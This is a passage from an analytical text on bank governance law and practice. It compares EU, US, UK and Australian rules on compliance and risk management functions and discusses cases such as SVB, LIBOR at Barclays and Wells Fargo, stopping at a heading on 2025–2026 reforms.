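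A better test would look at banks that were forced to strengthen their oversight. American law came close to providing such a test after the crisis by requiring banks above a certain size to have a risk committee on the board. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), Stulz and three colleagues found that setting up a committee did not, on average, reduce a bank's risk. They had not expected it to, since they think a committee's purpose is to keep risk at the level the board has chosen. A committee is also much weaker than a CRO who can refuse trades, so the result is little evidence about that kind of authority. But it is a reason to doubt that merely adding a body dedicated to risk makes a bank safer.

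### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology start-ups and their investors, had no chief risk officer (CRO) for about eight months. Its CRO gave up the role in April 2022, and her successor started around the turn of the year. SVB failed on 10 March 2023.

Deposits at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) roughly tripled during 2020 and 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, and the next day its customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

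The vacancy was probably not the main problem, because SVB bought most of the bonds while it had a CRO and had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk since 2017. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 concluded that managers had failed to manage basic risks, and that the board had neither received adequate information about those risks nor held managers accountable. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk. The vacancy probably made matters worse, because nobody at that level could press for action in the year that interest rates rose fastest.

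SVB's handling of its limits combined bad measurement with weak authority. In 2022, one of its models projected a loss from higher interest rates that exceeded the bank's limit. Managers responded by assuming that customers would keep their deposits at the bank longer, which lowered the estimated loss without reducing the actual risk. The Federal Reserve's review found little support for the new assumption. To enforce the limit, a risk officer would have needed the power to reject that change.

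The Federal Reserve criticised its own supervisors too. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors were independent of the bank and had legal powers that no CRO has, but they were slow to recognise how serious its problems were and too slow to make it fix the ones they had found.

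## The two functions in European and US law

The demands supervisors can make of a bank depend on the law. In the European Union, compliance, risk management and internal audit are each covered by separate legal provisions, with different exceptions for small firms. American federal rules describe risk management in much more detail and treat compliance largely as one of the risks to be managed. Since late 2025, American regulators have proposed exempting most large banks from their strictest rules on risk governance and have limited what examiners may formally criticise.

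### Three separate duties under MiFID

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) governed firms that traded investments, sold them or advised on them, including banks when they did this work. In 2006 the European Commission adopted an implementing directive, 2006/73/EC, on how these firms had to organise themselves, with compliance in Article 6, risk management in Article 7 and internal audit in Article 8. When the EU replaced MiFID, the Commission moved the three duties to Articles 22, 23 and 24 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which has applied since January 2018. The regulation binds firms directly, whereas member states had to write the 2006 directive into national law.

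Under Article 22, every firm must have a permanent and effective compliance function that works independently. Compliance staff monitor whether the firm's procedures are good enough to meet its obligations under MiFID, advise employees and watch how the firm handles complaints. They use a risk assessment to plan this monitoring and report at least once a year to the management body, the EU's term for the board or boards that run and oversee a firm. The management body appoints and replaces the compliance officer, who must report directly to it if they find a significant risk of a breach. Compliance staff may not take part in the services they monitor, and the firm may not pay them in a way that compromises their objectivity.

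Article 23 is less strict and requires an independent risk management function only where this is "appropriate and proportionate" to the nature, scale and complexity of the firm's business. Every firm must still have policies that identify its risks and, where appropriate, set the level of risk it will tolerate. A firm without an independent function must be able to show that these policies work. Article 24 applies the same test to internal audit, but any audit function must be separate from the firm's other functions.

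A small firm can therefore do without a risk management department, but it must have a compliance function. This makes sense for investment business, because a firm that only gives advice risks very little of its own money but can seriously harm its clients by recommending unsuitable products.

Article 22 is also narrower than the Basel Committee's idea of compliance, because it covers only obligations under MiFID. If the bank in the earlier example sold its interest-rate contract to pension funds in the EU, Article 22 would require compliance officers to monitor how the bank judged whether the contract suited the funds. Other laws would cover checks on money laundering.

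### Article 76 and the 2024 amendments

Banks must also follow the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013. Article 76 originally described only risk management in detail among the control functions. The risk management function had to be independent of the operational departments and have enough authority, resources and access to the management body. Its head had to be an independent senior manager. The bank could not remove that person without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function, meaning the directors who oversee the executives. Significant banks also needed a risk committee of non-executive directors.

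The directive gave the head of compliance no matching protection, much like the Basel Committee's guidelines. The EU closed most of this gap in Directive 2024/1619, which member states had to apply from 11 January 2026. Article 76 now covers all three internal control functions. Their heads must be independent senior managers with distinct responsibilities and direct access to the supervisory directors, and the bank cannot remove any of them without those directors' approval.

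The amended Article 76 is stronger than the MiFID rule on replacing a compliance officer. In a country such as Germany, where a bank has one board of executives and another that supervises them, the executives could make the decision under MiFID. Under Article 76, a chief executive who wants to dismiss a head of compliance for opposing a profitable fee first has to persuade people outside the management team.

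The amendments also bring the functions closer together, although EU law still gives compliance and risk management separate responsibilities. The control functions must jointly ensure that the bank identifies, measures and reports all its material risks, and compliance officers must make sure that its risk strategy takes account of compliance risk.

### When a smaller firm may combine the functions

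The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, adds detail in its guidelines on internal governance. National supervisors must follow the guidelines or explain why they do not. In the 2021 version, the EBA allowed banks to combine risk management and compliance, depending on their size and complexity, but not to combine internal audit with either. If a dedicated head of compliance would be disproportionate for a bank, the head of risk management or another senior person, such as the head of legal, may take the role if the duties do not conflict.

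In August 2025 the EBA published a draft revision to align the guidelines with the amended directive. The draft also covered a new duty for banks to record their senior managers' responsibilities.

The conditions for combining roles differ between the two sets of rules:

| Question | Investment business (Regulation 2017/565) | Banks (amended Article 76 and EBA guidelines) |
|---|---|---|
| Can a firm do without the function? | Compliance: never. Risk management and internal audit: yes, if a separate function would not be appropriate and proportionate | No, although a small bank may organise each function simply |
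| Can one person head compliance and risk management? | The regulation neither forbids nor expressly allows it | Yes, if the bank's activities do not justify two heads, the roles do not conflict, and the person has the knowledge, skills and time for both |
| Can compliance staff also do the work they monitor? | Only if the firm can show that separation would be disproportionate and that compliance remains effective | No, since control staff must be independent of operations |
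| Can internal audit share a head with another function? | No, if the firm has an audit function | No |

Suppose an eight-person firm advises clients on bonds. It needs a compliance function, but one of the partners could run it and still advise clients if the firm can show that hiring someone else would be disproportionate and that the arrangement works. The firm must also keep reviewing the arrangement. The partner would struggle to judge her own advice impartially, so another partner might check her files. The firm probably doesn't need a risk management department if it has sound policies on risk.

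A local bank with 60 employees has less freedom. It could make one senior manager head of both risk management and compliance, but she could not also run the lending department, because she would then be checking her own loans. Someone else would have to be responsible for internal audit.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EBA's counterpart for securities markets, was a little more flexible about audit in its 2020 guidelines on MiFID's compliance rules. It said firms should generally not combine compliance with internal audit, but accepted that a firm of two people might have to.

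A large bank can't use these exceptions, so it needs different people to head compliance and risk management. But the EBA allows a member of the management body to be in charge of a control function if that person's other duties don't compromise the function's independence. One executive director could therefore oversee both heads. EU law requires more separation than the Basel Committee does, but it doesn't go as far as the argument that the two functions should have different superiors.

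After 2008, supervisors found that independent risk officers had lacked the power to stop a trade. The EBA also touches on this problem. It allows but does not require a bank to give its head of risk management a veto over decisions made below board level, such as a large loan. If a bank does so, the EBA expects it to define what the veto covers and how the business can appeal.

### Risk committees and the chief risk officer in the United States

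Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 as its main response to the crisis. Section 165 requires the Federal Reserve to make large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, set up risk committees on their boards. At least one member of each committee must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The requirement first applied to listed holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

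The Federal Reserve implemented this through Regulation YY. Since a 2019 revision, its fuller requirements have applied to holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Their risk committees must work only on risk management, meet at least once a quarter and have a chair from outside the company's management.

These companies must also appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) who has worked with the risks of large, complex financial firms. The CRO oversees risk limits across the company, reports weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee, and answers directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. Regulation YY requires a holding company with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets to have a risk committee but not a CRO.

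Regulation YY contains no similar rule for a head of compliance. Her position depends instead on sources such as the 1987 rule on Bank Secrecy Act officers and the Federal Reserve's 2008 letter on compliance. American law therefore gives her more duties than protections.

These requirements may soon change. The law firm Mayer Brown expected the Federal Reserve to revise its section 165 rules during 2026 (*OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards*, 2026).

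### The OCC's heightened standards

The OCC supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve's rule applies to their parent companies. In 2010 the OCC began a programme of "heightened expectations" for how large banks govern risk, and in 2014 it turned the programme into formal guidelines called the heightened standards. The OCC wanted managers and boards to focus on strengthening risk management, in line with the aims of Dodd-Frank.

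The standards apply to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion, and to smaller ones that share a parent company with such a bank or that the OCC considers highly complex or unusually risky. They have more force than ordinary guidance because, under *§ 30.2 Purpose* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, the OCC may require a bank that falls short to submit a plan for correcting the problem.

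In the version in force in August 2026, the OCC divides duties among three groups that closely resemble the three lines model:

- **Front line units** earn revenue, cut costs, or provide operational support or technology. They are responsible for all the risks of their activities and set their own risk limits.
- **Independent risk management** designs the bank's written framework for governing risk, measures the bank's total exposure and sets limits on concentrations of risk.
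- **Internal audit** assesses the framework at least once a year, or has an outside firm do so, and reports to the board's audit committee.

The first group is broader than in the Basel Committee's model, where it includes only business units. An American bank's IT department is a front line unit because its mistakes can stop payments or expose customers' data, but the legal department ordinarily is not.

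A Chief Risk Executive leads each independent risk management unit and ranks one level below the chief executive. The board or its risk committee must approve this person's appointment, removal and pay, and no front line executive may oversee the unit. A bank can have more than one Chief Risk Executive.

The OCC also specifies what risk managers must do when they disagree with the business. Suppose a trading desk estimates that it could lose $30 million and the risk managers estimate $80 million. If the difference is significant, the risk managers must report it to the chief executive and to the board or its risk committee. If the chief executive sides with the desk, they must report that disagreement to the board or committee too. This duty would not have helped at UBS, whose risk managers apparently had no larger estimate to report.

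### Compliance risk as one of seven categories

The OCC tells banks to cover seven kinds of risk in their framework: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic risk. Reputation risk was also on the list until 9 June 2026, according to *OCC Heightened Standards (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D)* (2026) by the compliance vendor The Art of Service.

Front line managers are therefore responsible for the compliance risk of their own activities, as they are for credit risk. Independent risk managers must include compliance risk when they assess the bank's total exposure. The OCC adds in a footnote that a bank's compliance risk programme should be part of the overall framework. It does not define a separate compliance function in its description of the three groups, whereas the EU does in Article 22.

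This places compliance within a wider risk framework but does not require compliance officers to report to the CRO. The OCC defines independent risk management as any unit responsible for identifying, measuring, monitoring or controlling the bank's total risks. A compliance department that does this for compliance risk appears to qualify. If its head ranked directly below the chief executive, she could herself be a Chief Risk Executive, whom the bank could dismiss only with the approval of its board or risk committee.

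If the head of compliance reported to the general counsel instead, she would rank too low to hold that title. The arrangement might still be allowed, since the legal department is not ordinarily a front line unit, but she would lose the protection that comes with the title. An American head of compliance's protection therefore depends partly on whom she reports to, whereas the amended Article 76 protects a European head of compliance because of the post she holds.

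The American approach, with its single framework, makes it easier for boards to notice patterns across different kinds of risk. If three departments each report on money laundering, failed payments and bad loans in their own way, directors may struggle to see that one fast-growing business causes all three. But the framework also has to follow the bank's risk appetite in every category, and the OCC defines risk appetite as the level and types of risk that the board and managers are willing to assume. A bank still may not decide how many breaches of law to tolerate, though the definition could be misread that way. The Federal Reserve rejected that idea in 2008, and the OCC says that risk appetite must be consistent with regulatory requirements.

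### The proposal to raise the threshold to $700 billion

On 23 December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to apply the heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, fourteen times the existing threshold. According to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), the OCC calculated that the number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight. Mayer Brown gave a fall from 31 organisations to five. The two counts may differ because one parent company can own several covered banks.

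The proposal is not final. The threshold was still $50 billion in August 2026, and the OCC's list of bulletins issued by 13 November contains no final rule on the subject (OCC, 2026). The OCC already dropped another set of requirements for large banks in March 2026, when it rescinded its recovery planning guidelines for banks with at least $100 billion in assets (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks*, 2026).

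The OCC wants to reduce the burden on mid-sized banks and concentrate on those that could most damage the banking system. It considers the standards too prescriptive for the rest, which could otherwise design frameworks suited to their size and complexity. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency, told Congress in June 2026 that after the crisis Washington "too often sought to eliminate rather than manage risks" (OCC, *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Activities*, 2026). He argued that this had pushed financial activity into less regulated parts of the economy.

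A $60 billion bank with ordinary loans and deposits may well gain little from a detailed division of duties designed for the country's largest banks. That argument is weaker for a $300 billion bank. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $200 billion in assets, and its failure in 2023 led the government to guarantee all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The heightened standards did not apply to SVB, because it was a state-chartered bank that the Federal Reserve supervised, so its failure is not evidence of whether they work. But it shows that a bank with well under $700 billion in assets can threaten the wider financial system.

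For a $300 billion national bank, the most important loss would probably be the board's vote on dismissing a Chief Risk Executive. Regulation YY would still require its parent company to have a CRO who reports to the risk committee, but it does not give the committee a vote on removing him. The OCC could still apply the standards to a highly complex or risky bank below the threshold, but it would have to recognise the danger in time and defend its decision to the bank. According to Orrick, the OCC also said that exempt banks must still manage their risks robustly.

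The rules could change even for the largest banks. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC asked for comments on, among other things, whether banks should have more freedom to decide which group performs which task. It also asked whether to drop the rules on pay, which may duplicate other requirements, and whether to stop reviewing a bank's procedures and processes and look only at its policies. That last change could matter a great deal, because Credit Suisse had a policy of limits on Archegos but its process for enforcing them failed.

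### The August 2026 rule on examiners

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a joint rule that changes what examiners may demand of any bank the two agencies supervise. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The agencies want examiners to prioritise material financial risks over concerns about policies, process, documentation and other non-financial risks.

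The rule concerns two kinds of finding. The first is an "unsafe or unsound practice", which the agencies can order a bank to stop. In serious cases, they can also fine the bank or end its deposit insurance. The second, a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA), is less severe. Examiners present it to the board, and the bank must correct it.

Congress never defined an unsafe or unsound practice. Courts often relied on a 1966 description by John Horne, a senior regulator, who said it was conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that could, if continued, lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC kept the requirement that the conduct be contrary to those standards, but replaced the possibility of abnormal risk with a likelihood of material financial harm.

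| Finding | Must the conduct be imprudent? | What harm must the examiner show? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Yes | Material harm to the bank's finances, either likely or already done, or a likely material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund |
| MRA for imprudent conduct | Yes | The same kinds of harm, but the examiner need only reasonably expect them under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions |
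| MRA for breaking a banking law | No | No financial harm, although the agencies intend to act only on substantive violations |
| Supervisory observation | No | None, but examiners may not treat the observation like an MRA |

Harm to a bank's finances means financial losses or other damage to its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. A non-financial problem counts only if it is likely to cause such harm. The agencies give the example of a bank that runs unsupported operating systems and does not install security updates, so criminals could shut down its services. Examiners can treat this as unsafe if the likely financial harm is large enough.

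The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

### A lower bar for breaches of law

Under the August rule, examiners can criticise a breach of law more easily than bad risk management. A violation is substantive if it forms a pattern, is widespread or involves misconduct by insiders. It is also substantive if it has more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, records or customers, or requires more than minimal repayments. The OCC and FDIC say that "more than minimal" is a lower threshold than "material", and that harm to customers need not be financial.

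If the software fault that delayed 3,000 replies to complaints past a legal deadline had happened at an American bank and cost $20,000 to repair, an examiner could issue an MRA because the delays were widespread, provided that the deadline came from a banking law. The same bank's risk managers might also be unable to explain why they changed an assumption in their model of interest rate losses. That problem may be far more dangerous, but the examiner could only make an observation unless she could reasonably expect material harm to follow.

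The agencies have thus built the distinction between obeying rules and choosing risks into their supervision. They want to leave directors and managers free to make everyday decisions according to their business judgment and risk tolerance. Chancellor Chandler gave Citigroup's directors similar freedom in 2009, but he was protecting them from shareholders, who could vote them out. The FDIC pays insured depositors when a bank fails, so it has a stronger reason to question the bank's risks before they turn into losses.

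Compliance officers' advantage may be temporary. On the same day, the OCC published a separate proposal on MRAs for violations of laws and regulations.

### The reasons and the objections

The agencies received 36 comments on their proposal. Supporters complained that many findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees spent more and more time on examiners' demands. One supporter argued that widespread use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision, where examiners set requirements bank by bank. A bank can comment on a proposed rule or challenge it in court, but a confidential finding is harder to contest, especially when the examiner will be back next year.

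The agencies also cited the bank failures of 2023 as evidence that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, and a long list can distract the bank and its examiners from the problem that could destroy it. But the Federal Reserve mainly faulted its supervisors for being slow. A higher bar for criticism might help supervisors set priorities, but it would not make them act faster.

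Opponents argued that weak policies and procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' supervisory experience, but they cited no data on that experience in their reply. Several of the best-known losses support the opponents. Barings let Nick Leeson monitor his own trading, and this procedural fault was present while his reports still looked good. Credit Suisse's risk managers set no deadlines for bringing Archegos back under its limit. However, these are only cases in which a large loss followed, and many banks with weak procedures never suffer one.

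Another objection was that examiners would have to wait until it was too late. The agencies answered that an MRA requires a lower probability of harm than an unsafe practice does, and that examiners could have used one against SVB because a considerable rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. But SVB had bought most of its bonds by then, and once rates had begun to rise, it could not sell them without a loss. Examiners would have needed to object in 2020 or 2021, when rates were close to zero and it was harder to argue that a steep rise was reasonably foreseeable.

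Rare disasters are difficult to fit into the definition. Suppose a bank runs a strategy with a 3% chance each year of losing most of its capital. Such a loss is not likely next year, but the chance is about 26% over ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and passes 50% only in the twenty-third year. The agencies declined to set a time horizon or a minimum percentage, because examiners would have to consider how certain and how large the harm was in each case. Examiners therefore have some room to act against the strategy, but the bank can argue that they are speculating. One commenter had suggested a test of what would happen under plausible stress, which would suit such risks better.

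Critics also thought the rule would be harsher on small banks. A $50 million loss would be 10% of capital for a bank with $500 million in capital, but only 0.1% for one with $50 billion. The agencies promised to offset this by lowering the threshold for material harm for banks whose size and complexity make them riskier, and by looking at single business lines if necessary. They did not say how large the adjustment would be.

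The agencies' weakest reply concerned incentives. Commenters feared that banks would spend less on controls to improve their financial results, since examiners would say less about controls in a profitable year. The agencies answered that they expect banks to operate prudently. Before 2008, supervisors expected much the same of banks whose bonuses rewarded revenue. Commenters also objected that the rule ignores the harm one bank can do to others. The agencies agreed that these powers did not focus on systemic risk but thought the system would benefit if each bank dealt with its largest financial risks.

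The rule's effect depends largely on how examiners use it. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warned that the shift towards material risk may remain largely theoretical without internal safeguards and a change of culture among supervisors. Examiners can still write observations about poor procedures, and a cautious bank may treat these as orders regardless of the rule. A less cautious bank may ignore them, and its own risk managers would then have to argue for better procedures without being able to warn the board that a formal finding was likely.

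A large national bank that put its risk managers under the head of trading would immediately breach the heightened standards, even if no loss were in sight, but this might not count as an unsafe practice under the August definition. The OCC and FDIC describe that definition as distinct from the safety standards they issue under another part of the law, so the OCC could presumably still demand a plan to restore the risk managers' independence. If the threshold for the heightened standards rises to $700 billion, the OCC would generally lose that option for banks below the threshold, unless it first decided that a particular bank was complex or risky enough to cover.

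## Conduct risk and personal accountability

Under the August 2026 rule, American examiners can criticise a bank for breaking the law or for endangering its own finances. A bank can harm its customers or distort a market without clearly doing either, and neither compliance nor risk management was clearly responsible for preventing that. After the financial crisis, regulators called this danger conduct risk. Britain and Australia also made banks state which executive would answer for each part of the business.

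### Three definitions of conduct risk

In 2011 Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) used the term "conduct risk" for the risk that a firm's behaviour leads to poor outcomes for customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over this work in 2013, extended the idea to wholesale markets and expected firms to define it themselves. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, prefers the word "misconduct". In a 2018 toolkit it defined this as conduct that falls short of expected standards, whether legal, professional, ethical or internal to the firm.

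The Basel Committee leaves each bank's directors and senior managers to define conduct risk. It lists three sources of past cases: mis-selling products; breaking rules on matters such as tax, money laundering and sanctions; and manipulating markets, including benchmark interest rates.

These approaches can classify the same behaviour differently. A lawful savings product that leaves most customers worse off is a conduct risk under the FSA's definition, but it is misconduct under the FSB's only if someone can name a standard the bank failed to meet. A trader who tries to manipulate a rate and fails has harmed nobody but has still fallen short of the FSB's standards. The Basel Committee's second category is hard to distinguish from compliance risk, so a bank could rename its compliance reports and believe it had dealt with conduct risk.

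Conduct risk also overlaps with operational risk, which the Basel Committee defines as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. This definition refers to the bank's own losses. The table applies the three terms to four events. In it, conduct risk means harm to customers or markets, whether or not the bank breaks a specific rule.

| Event | Compliance risk | Operational risk | Conduct risk |
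|---|---|---|---|
| The bank misses the deadline for a suspicious activity report | Yes | Yes, if a fine is likely | Not unless someone suffers from the delay |
| A flood damages an empty office | No | Yes | No |
| A lawful savings product leaves most customers worse off | Only if it breaches a code or standard | Only if customers may sue | Yes |
| A trader persuades a colleague to shade a benchmark rate | Depends on the rules in force | Yes, if a fine or lawsuit is likely | Yes |

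In Britain, part of conduct risk has since become compliance risk. Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so a compliance officer who objects to the savings product can now cite a rule. The duty generally doesn't cover business with professional clients, such as large pension funds, and it would not have covered a rate that banks set among themselves.

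### LIBOR: a practice without its own rule

Until the early 2020s, lenders and traders around the world used the London interbank offered rate (LIBOR) to set the interest on loans and derivatives. Every working day, each bank on a panel of large banks stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. For most of the 2000s, the panel for the dollar rate had 16 banks, and the organisers discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight.

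Suppose one bank raises its figure by 0.04 percentage points and stays among the middle eight. The average rises by 0.04 ÷ 8 = 0.005 points. If a trader at that bank is due to receive three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion, he gains $10 billion × 0.00005 × ¼ = $125,000, and the other party to the contract loses the same amount.

Barclays' derivatives traders made at least 257 requests of this kind between 2005 and 2009. During the crisis, the bank also understated its borrowing costs because senior managers worried about how the press would read a high figure. In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, and American authorities imposed penalties of $360 million.

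Submitting LIBOR rates became a regulated activity in Britain only in April 2013. Before then, compliance officers had no specific rule to test the submissions against, but the FSA was still able to fine Barclays under broad principles that already applied to it, including a duty to observe proper standards of market conduct. Under LIBOR's published definition, submissions were also supposed to reflect the bank's own borrowing rate, regardless of its traders' profits. Concerns about LIBOR reached compliance staff at Barclays' investment bank three times in 2007 and 2008, and the FSA found that the staff failed to deal with the concerns effectively each time. The lack of a specific rule helps to explain why nobody tested the submissions routinely, but not why compliance officers did so little once they had been warned.

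The law was less clear about whether the traders were criminals. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays. The trial judges had in effect told the juries that a submission influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be genuine, which was a question for the juries to decide. The court also said that properly instructed juries would have had ample evidence to convict. A compliance officer in 2007 might therefore have struggled to prove that a particular submission was false, but could still have objected to the conflict of interest, because people whose pay depended on the rate were asking colleagues to move it.

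A trader who nudged LIBOR in his own favour made a loss less likely, so he would not breach a value-at-risk limit and risk managers would have nothing to report. A profit of $125,000 would hardly stand out at a large bank. Because their own models used LIBOR, risk managers could have justified comparing the bank's submissions with what it actually paid to borrow. In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal made a similar comparison from outside, using the cost of insuring the banks' debt, and found several banks' submissions suspiciously low.

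Internal auditors could have asked to see the procedure for making submissions. Barclays had no specific controls over its submissions until December 2009. But the managers of the trading desks were best placed to notice traders' requests, and some of the traders who made them were senior.

### Wells Fargo: rules that nobody enforced

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, pressed its branch staff to sell several products to every household. Many met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million. Its staff might have opened 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted 565,000 credit card applications without customers' permission. A wider review later found 3.5 million possibly unauthorised accounts.

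Opening an account without the customer's consent already broke consumer law and Wells Fargo's own policies. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for such conduct over five years, so its control staff knew a good deal about it. In April 2017 an investigation for the independent directors blamed a decentralised structure in which the control functions deferred to the business. The retail bank's chief risk officer reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and the central risk department had little authority over her.

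Wells Fargo's lawyers focused on costs they could quantify, such as fines and refunds, and expected these to be modest. The unauthorised accounts had produced few fees, and early refunds came to about $2.6 million. Anyone ranking problems by their expected cost to the bank would have ranked this one low. But in February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, a restriction that lasted until June 2025, and in 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

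A better definition of conduct risk might have helped at Barclays. At Wells Fargo, as at many banks before 2008, the control functions lacked the power or the will to overrule a profitable division. American authorities did punish individuals at Wells Fargo. In January 2020, more than three years after the scandal broke, the OCC announced settlements in which the former chief executive, John Stumpf, paid $17.5 million and the former chief risk officer (CRO), Michael Loughlin, paid $1.25 million.

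### How the Senior Managers regime works

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which had examined the failure of HBOS, complained in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The FCA runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

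The regulators divide the top jobs in a bank into numbered functions. The PRA (2026) list includes Chief Risk (SMF4) and Compliance Oversight (SMF16), as well as the chief executive, the head of internal audit and the chairs of the main board committees. The PRA approves the head of risk with the FCA's consent, while the FCA alone approves the head of compliance. British rules thus treat the two as different jobs, although one person may hold more than one function if the regulators agree.

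Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he or she must answer for. The bank also draws up a map of how the statements fit together. Some responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, must appear in somebody's statement. Less senior staff who could cause significant harm fall under the Certification Regime, which requires the bank itself to check every year that they are fit for their jobs. Broader conduct rules require staff to act with integrity, skill and care.

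To punish a senior manager under the duty of responsibility, a regulator has to show that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement
2. the manager was responsible at the time for the activity concerned
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

Parliament had first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it moved the burden to the regulators in 2016.

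Suppose traders at a British bank influenced its benchmark submissions today. The regulators would ask the head of trading what he did to keep traders away from the submitters, and the head of compliance whether her staff tested the submissions. The CRO would probably face fewer questions, unless his statement of responsibilities covered the models that used the rate. If nobody's statement mentioned benchmark submissions, the gap should be visible on the bank's responsibilities map before anything went wrong. Such a map would have been useful at Credit Suisse, where neither head of Prime Services thought he was responsible for the swaps with Archegos.

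One case shows what reasonable steps can mean. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on assurances from the system's supplier without properly checking that it was ready.

The first of the three conditions seems to protect managers who take lawful risks, as Delaware's courts do. But the PRA's rules require firms to have effective risk management, so a bank that runs its risk department badly may be breaking them even if each of its trades is legal. Senior managers must also follow their own conduct rules, which require them, for example, to take reasonable steps to control the business they run.

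### Australia's version

By 2020 Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore had adopted similar regimes and Ireland was planning one, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Australia started with its largest banks in 2018. After a royal commission exposed widespread misconduct in the industry, Parliament passed the Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025.

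In Australia, as in Britain, named executives answer for risk management and for compliance, and larger firms must submit statements and maps. The executives must take reasonable steps to prevent anything that would damage the firm's prudential standing, meaning its soundness in the eyes of its regulators, and to prevent material breaches of certain financial laws. The first duty roughly matches the work of risk management, and the second that of compliance. An executive can therefore be at fault for a danger to the bank even if the bank has broken no other law. However, neither duty clearly covers a product that lawfully harms only customers.

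Australia checks appointments less closely than Britain and relies more on pay. Australian firms decide whether a candidate is suitable and then register them, whereas British regulators have so far approved senior managers in advance. Australian firms must hold back at least 40% of an executive's bonus for four years, with an exemption for small amounts, and reduce it if the executive fails in these duties. Regulators can also disqualify the executive, but the law sets no fine for an individual's own breach of the duties.

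### What the evaluations and cases found

The PRA evaluated the British regime in 2019 and 2020. It surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms and their senior managers, polled its own supervisors, held interviews and reviewed regulatory data. Of the firms that responded, 96% said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry, as did 94% of the senior managers. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

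Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than 10% of 1,500 institutions. This is a minor weakness, since a random sample of about 120 firms would be accurate to within about four percentage points when 96% of them gave the same answer. A bigger problem is that firms were telling the PRA, their own supervisor, what they thought of its rules, and the PRA advised caution for this reason. There was also no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime.

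The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed bank employees instead. The share who thought their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This rise is more believable than the 96% figure, but the mix of employees surveyed changed over the period, and other reforms were under way.

Penalties were rare in the early years. Between March 2016 and September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* (2020). The PRA opened investigations into 26 people from January 2016, though the cases it had concluded mostly concerned older standards. In the best-known case, the two regulators together fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.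 Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, bringing the total close to the £1.1 million reported by the journalist Huw Jones. Lawyers told Jones they were surprised by how few sanctions there had been.

Few fines could mean that the regime deterred bad conduct or that regulators were slow to use it. The PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for everyday supervision. When the PRA writes to a bank about a problem, it increasingly asks which senior manager will fix it. The PRA's figures on appointments are also ambiguous. In the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications for approval and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally refused anyone, but some of those withdrawals may have been refusals in effect.

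### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

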